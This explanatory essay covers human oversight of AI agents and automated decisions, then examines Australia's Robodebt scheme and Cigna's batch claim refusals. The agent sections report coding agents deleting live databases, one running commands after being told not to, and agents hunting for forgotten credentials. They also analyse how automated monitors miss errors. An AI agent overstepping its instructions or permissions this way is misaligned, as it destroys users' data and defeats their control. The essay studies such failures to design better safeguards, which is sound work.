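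Mitchell and colleagues recommend making that step explicit. An agent could ask users to record their own decision before it shows its recommendation, or ask what evidence would change their minds before they approve something important. It could also offer several options instead of one plan to accept or reject. They acknowledge that early evidence suggests people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI. A company that competes on convenience has little incentive to add such pauses.

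Pauses also use up the time that agents are supposed to save. If an agent takes 100 actions and waits two minutes before each, the user loses three hours and 20 minutes. If it waits only before the two actions that change something outside its own workspace, the user loses four minutes and has a better reason to read each request.

The software then has to identify those two actions correctly. Crane says Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from altering or destroying live systems. The guardrails did not stop this command. He also describes a December 2025 incident in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee admitted that the mode that should have prevented this had a serious bug.

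Crane concludes that the service that carries out an action should enforce the pause, instead of relying on rules the model is supposed to read and obey. His own case supports this, because the agent deleted his database by sending a command straight to Railway. If Railway had asked for confirmation, the check would have applied to any agent or tool that sent the command. The request would have to reach a person through a channel the agent could not use, such as a text message, or the agent might confirm it itself.

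### Automated monitors

Another program can check an agent's actions as fast as the agent takes them. A study by Wang and colleagues suggests that there would often be errors for such a program to find. They analysed 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents worked together. The error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run. In a run of 100 steps, that would mean an error at step 18 that shows up at about step 85.

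In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of all the failed runs, but no response removed the error. Because a warning addressed to the agents may have no effect, a monitor needs the power to stop the agent or call a person.

Wang and colleagues judged that independent programs reading this unused evidence could have detected most of the errors, but they did not build and test one. They also had an AI model, Claude, analyse the runs. In 37 of the 88 runs that allowed a comparison, Claude traced the error to an earlier step than human labellers had marked. However, Claude had the information that every run had failed, which makes early signs much easier to pick out. A real monitor would not have it, and the study included no successful runs for measuring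 how often a monitor would raise a false alarm.

False alarms matter because they put the work of reviewing back on the user. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises about ten false alarms for every harmful action it could catch. After dismissing several false alarms, a user may well dismiss a real one.

A monitor can also share the agent's faults, especially if both run on the same model or rely on the same information. Suppose an agent makes one harmful mistake in 1,000 actions and an independent monitor misses 5% of those mistakes. Then one action in 20,000 is a harmful mistake that gets through. If the monitor shares the agent's misunderstanding in half of the cases, misses all of those, and still misses 5% of the rest, the rate rises to about one in 1,900, more than ten times as high. A monitor that relied on the same assumption,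 that PocketOS's volume belonged to the staging environment, would not have flagged the deletion.

Giving the monitor a different source of information helps more than adding a second model's assessment. In the PocketOS case, a short program could have checked with Railway which environment the volume belonged to and blocked the deletion of anything live. Simple programs can also catch some failures that don't appear in agents' own reports. Wang and colleagues ran a text search over 58 of the records they drew on and found 26 in which a content filter had shut down the model directing the other agents. In those cases, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written, which would have looked to a user like a finished result.

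### Narrow permissions and a way back

Limits on what an agent can do still work when the agent misinterprets an instruction, monitoring fails to detect the error, or the user responds too slowly. For example, Replit's agent could not have deleted live data if it had been able to reach only a separate test database.

Narrow permissions take effort to set up, and they sometimes stop the agent from finishing its work. People who have interrupted a task several times to grant access are likely to grant more access than the task needs. The safest option therefore has to be the easiest to choose, and with Railway's tokens it was not. Old credentials also have to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent searching files for a way past an obstacle may find credentials its user has forgotten.

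Where an agent must be able to make destructive changes, a delay before those changes become permanent can be more useful than a pause before the agent acts. Railway's 48-hour rule lets the agent continue at once and gives the user two days to notice a mistake. Crane needed less than ten minutes, so two days would have been ample. But the 48 hours can run out while nobody is watching. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday, 63 hours pass before the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday. A longer delay would cover the weekend and add little expense beyond storage, except where the law or a customer requires prompt deletion.

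Restoring the agent to an earlier point is a weaker protection than restoring the data. Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. They also cite evidence that a restored agent can repeat completed actions, including payments. An email that somebody has read, or private data that has left the company, cannot be called back. For such actions, a pause beforehand is still worth the delay.

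### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
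- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 ties the strength of these measures to the system's risk, autonomy and context, but it sets no minimum time for a decision. A stop button would have been no use against a deletion that took nine seconds. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether anyone could realistically do it at each decision. An agent's provider could meet this objection with the remedies above, such as delayed deletion, but the article does not name them.

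These duties do not yet apply. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed its high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as education and the administration of justice, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

Even then, Article 14 will not cover many agents, because Gardhouse and colleagues find that agents usually count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. A general coding agent like those at Replit and PocketOS would probably not have to meet the requirement, no matter what it could delete, while a system that decides whether someone qualifies for public benefits would.

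## Benefit debts and insurance refusals issued faster than they could be checked

Taking half an hour, or even a week, to decide a doubtful case about an old benefit payment or a medical bill would do little harm. Yet between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing it money, mostly without anyone checking the calculation. Under the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, the government compared the income that people on benefits had declared with the pay their employers had reported to the tax office, and demanded repayment when the two seemed to disagree.

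A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can demand documents and question witnesses, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. In its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Robodebt sums are in Australian dollars.

### How averaging invented a debt

Australian law based each benefit payment on what the person actually earned that fortnight. The tax office's figures covered whatever period the employer had stated, often a full year. Unless the person supplied better information, the software spread the total evenly:

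assumed income per fortnight = total pay ÷ fortnights in the period

Suppose someone has no work for half a year and correctly receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight. They then work for the other 13 fortnights, earning $2,000 a fortnight and claiming no benefit. Their employer reports $26,000 for the year. Under a simplified income test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight.

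| During the 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $150 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $600 | $600 |
| Total overpayment | $0 | $5,850 |
| Debt with the scheme's 10% penalty | $0 | $6,435 |

A short job could be enough to create a debt. *Is Robodebt targeting pensioners now?*, by the Australian pensioners' association CPSA, gives the example of a person who earns $4,000 in four weeks of full-time work. Averaged over a year, that is $154 a fortnight, which under the same invented rule creates a debt of about $650 before the penalty.

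Averaging is reliable only when pay is steady. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Replying to the department did not always help. Some people went online and confirmed that their annual total was correct, without being warned that the software would then average it.

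### From 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week

The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had compared these records for years, but it had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Staff examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain a large overpayment. They contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. The government had identified 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. Staff would have needed 43 years to review them at the old pace, whereas the new system could send a notice for each in 43 weeks.

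The department achieved this speed by leaving out the investigation. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. The error rate probably also rose because staff had already examined the most promising files from those years, so the remaining mismatches were less likely to involve a real debt of any size.

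The department had evidence that many people would never reply, because only about 40% made contact in its 2015 pilots. Many notices concerned benefits from years earlier and went to old addresses or online accounts that people no longer checked. The department also left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

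The department introduced the system in stages, and the last trial involved about 1,000 people. But it then moved to full scale without properly evaluating the earlier stages or fixing known faults, so the trials protected almost nobody.

### Why warnings and rulings did not stop it

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received legal warnings before the scheme began. The table draws on the Commission's account.

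| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | The department's own lawyers say averaging may not comply with the law | The proposal to Cabinet leaves out averaging and says no new law is necessary |
| December 2016 | A national welfare organisation writes to the minister about false debts | Ministers defend the scheme and attack its critics |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members cancel individual debts because averaging can't prove them | Officials correct those cases and continue averaging |
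| August 2018 | Outside solicitors say in a draft opinion that the method is not permissible | Officials neither have it finalised nor act on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers find no legal basis for averaging in a Federal Court case | Officials recalculate that person's debt as nil and seek further advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reaches the same view | The government settles a second court case and stops relying on averaging alone on 19 November |

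People detected the problems fairly quickly. Social security complaints to the Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, almost doubled between October and December 2016, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023). The Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, about four months after the full launch, but the scheme continued for another 34 months.

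Some delay was unavoidable because investigations and court cases take time. But the government took only about two months to end averaging after it received the Solicitor-General's advice. If officials had acted as promptly on the solicitors' draft, they could have ended the practice about a year earlier.

The tribunal rulings had little effect because each cancelled only one debt. The department could have appealed any ruling it disagreed with to a higher level of the tribunal, which might have settled the general question. It did not appeal, although the law required officials to have due regard to the tribunal's relevant decisions. Nobody published the first-level rulings, so other people facing the same kind of debt could not easily learn about them.

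Officials had some support for their position. A departmental lawyer wrote in 2017 that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, but cited no law or court ruling. In April that year, the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts from the information available, though departmental staff had contributed heavily to the report. The Commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and the Australian Government's response later quoted the Commissioner's phrase "venality, incompetence and cowardice". People further from these decisions may have relied on the Ombudsman's report in good faith, but slowness cannot explain why senior officials left out or ignored advice they already had.

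To remedy this, the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that agencies finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not, bring important tribunal rulings to senior officers, and generally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it. It also recommends that a tribunal publish significant rulings. These rules would get warnings to the right people sooner, but they can't make those people act. Publishing a ruling would at least make it harder to ignore.

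### Refunds and compensation

*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the Royal Commission, estimates that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. In 2020 the government announced that it would cancel debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The Commission puts the refunds at $746 million, paid to about 381,000 people. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that Scott Morrison, who had approved the scheme's development as social services minister, apologised as prime minister in June 2020.

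A class action settlement added about $112 million in 2022. The lawyers later appealed that settlement because the Commission had uncovered new evidence, including attempts by officials to mislead investigators. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of $3,800 each. It puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The 2015 budget had forecast savings of $1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, of which this scheme was the largest part.

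Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated on 21 October 2026, says that claimants can choose a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, with payments that should begin in mid-2028. Someone who received a notice in September 2016 and chooses an assessment may be paid nearly 12 years later. The government has promised to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

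The Robodebt scandal has made ministers more sensitive to similar complaints. In November 2026 the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, confirmed a pause in the tax office's "nudge" letters about unpaid retirement contributions after reports compared them with Robodebt, according to *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations* (Tse, 2026). The pause shows that a government can stop sending letters while it investigates, though the comparison doesn't prove that the letters were wrong.

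### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per refusal

Robodebt removed staff from most decisions. Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, kept doctors in the process but had them do almost no reviewing, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, PXDX, checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which the company considers the test or treatment appropriate. Former employees said that when it was not, doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

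The 1.2-second figure comes from internal documents covering two months of 2022, when Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests in this way. It is an average, so it does not show how long a doctor spent on any particular claim. At that rate, all the refusals together would have taken about 100 hours. One former Cigna doctor estimated that 50 claims took even less time, 10 seconds in total or 0.2 seconds each. An average person reads fewer than five words in 1.2 seconds, and even the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer reported spending on each target is about 17 times as long.

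A separate spreadsheet listed how many cases each doctor had handled. One doctor had handled 121,000 in two months. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that the cases were all refusals, and the company did not answer detailed questions about them.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the review comes after treatment, so nobody is denied care. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Nobody outside Cigna knows how many claims PXDX approves. A large number would support Cigna's statement that PXDX is meant to speed up payment, but it would not show that anyone had reviewed the refusals.

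Two Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California in 2023, arguing that state rules require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". The complaint repeats the 1.2-second figure but seems to rely on the same investigation, so it is not independent confirmation.

Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, alleged that the company timed doctors' reviews on a dashboard and used their speed to decide raises and bonuses, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We’re Reading*. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors.

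### What a minimum review time would cost

A regulator could require doctors to spend a minimum time on each refusal. The staff this would need follows from:

doctors needed = refusals × minutes per refusal ÷ (60 × working hours per doctor)

The table assumes 300,000 refusals in two months and 320 working hours per doctor in that time.

| Time per refusal | Total hours | Full-time doctors |
|---|---|---|
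| 1.2 seconds | 100 | Less than 1 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 78 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 | 156 |

Muney told the reporters that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors and would add to the cost of medicine. He was right about the hiring, but Cigna's savings depended on avoiding it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list and estimated that it would then refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives said an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim before a doctor reviewed it, so Cigna would have lost money by refusing these tests after a full review.

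A shorter check might still have been affordable. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a ten-minute look at the file costs $25, well below the $135 saved. A minimum time would not guarantee a proper review, since a doctor could leave a file open and do something else. Regulators could also plant test claims that doctors should approve and count how many they refuse.

### Appeals as a check

Insurers and governments often answer criticism of fast decisions by pointing to the right to appeal. An appeal is a human response to an error, but it relies on the person harmed to notice the mistake and prove it. The number of errors it corrects is:

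errors corrected = wrong refusals × share appealed × share of those appeals that succeed

Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX refusal. If a hypothetical 10% of its 300,000 refusals were wrong, and every appeal against a wrong refusal succeeded, appeals would correct 1,500 of 30,000 errors. The appeal rate may be far lower across American insurers. PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million refusals in 2021. At that rate, appeals would correct only 60 of the 30,000 errors.

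Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was one of the few who persisted. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would probably have needed a test to prove one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided in his favour, and Cigna eventually paid.

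| What happened | Time |
|---|---|
| A Cigna doctor signed a refusal | 1.2 seconds on average |
| Australia's system sent a debt notice | One every 30 seconds on average, day and night |
| Van Terheyden won his appeal | 7 months after the test |
| Australians had to find old payslips | Some payslips were about 5 years old |
| Australia stopped relying on averaging alone | 3 years and 2 months after the full launch |
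| The court approved the second Robodebt settlement | 9 years and 9 months after the full launch |

The 30-second figure measures how many notices the system sent, not how long each one took to produce. Finding payslips could take an afternoon or be impossible, because the department's website had advised people to keep them for only six months and some employers had gone out of business.

A slow appeal is less of a problem for the institution than for the person appealing, because the institution often keeps the disputed money in the meantime. It can also settle the few appeals it receives and leave the rule unchanged, as Australia's department did with the tribunal rulings. Appeals would reveal more errors if agencies had to look for other cases with the same cause whenever an appeal succeeded.

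### What speed did to the people affected

In *Decision Time*, a paper on the ethics of fast automated decisions, Susser (2022) distinguishes duration (how long a judgement takes), timing (when the system steps in), frequency (how often it evaluates people) and lived time (how people experience its speed). Susser separates them only for analysis, because a shorter process can also run more often.

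A quick decision leaves out evidence that takes time to gather. In Susser's example, a post looks like a death threat until later messages show that it was a joke between friends about a surprise party. In the case of Robodebt, people's payslips already contained the missing evidence, but the software could raise a debt without it.

The delay made that evidence harder to find. If the department had queried a payment in the same fortnight, most people could have produced a payslip. Years later, many had lost the proof and spent the money. Cigna also judged claims after the test had been done, when patients could no longer decline it, and a refusal left them with the bill.

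Reviews also became more frequent. The department had previously reviewed selected files once a year, but Robodebt pursued debts from several past years at once. Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, twice received demands for more than $14,000. Before Cigna added the nerve test to its list, it had paid every claim for the test without review.

A calculation that took the computer a moment could cause months of worry. Some families received notices at Christmas, and some people first heard of their debt from a collector. Two mothers whose sons took their own lives after receiving Robodebt notices gave their accounts to the court that approved the compensation.

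Susser uses the word *displacement* for moving burdens from one part of a decision process to another. Suppose each Robodebt notice took its recipient five hours of searching, telephoning and uploading. Then 20,000 notices a week would create 100,000 hours of unpaid work, equal to about 2,600 people working 38 hours each. The department's budget did not include this time. Some of the work came back to the department, which had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries because the website worked so badly.

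### When fast decisions help

Susser does not argue that speed is always bad, and slow decisions can hurt the same people. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit and each application takes an officer half an hour. Ten officers working 40 hours a week would take twelve and a half weeks. If software could safely approve 80% of the applications at once, the officers would finish the rest in two and a half weeks, and the ten weeks saved would matter a great deal to someone with no income.

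Software can also treat people more consistently than a large staff can, since two officers may reach different conclusions from the same facts. But a consistent rule is fair only if it accounts for the differences that matter, and Robodebt treated people with irregular work as if they earned a steady wage. Consistency did make the errors easier to correct in one respect, because the government could cancel hundreds of thousands of debts together once it accepted that averaging income was wrong.

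Automation works best where a decision doesn't depend on missing facts or medical judgement. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, automatically block payment for wrongly coded claims, but their system does not refuse payment on medical grounds. Cigna could similarly keep the fast approvals it describes and have a doctor read the file before every medical refusal. The company would pay for some unnecessary tests, but no patient would have to spend seven months recovering $350. It could check a sample of approvals later and correct the list.
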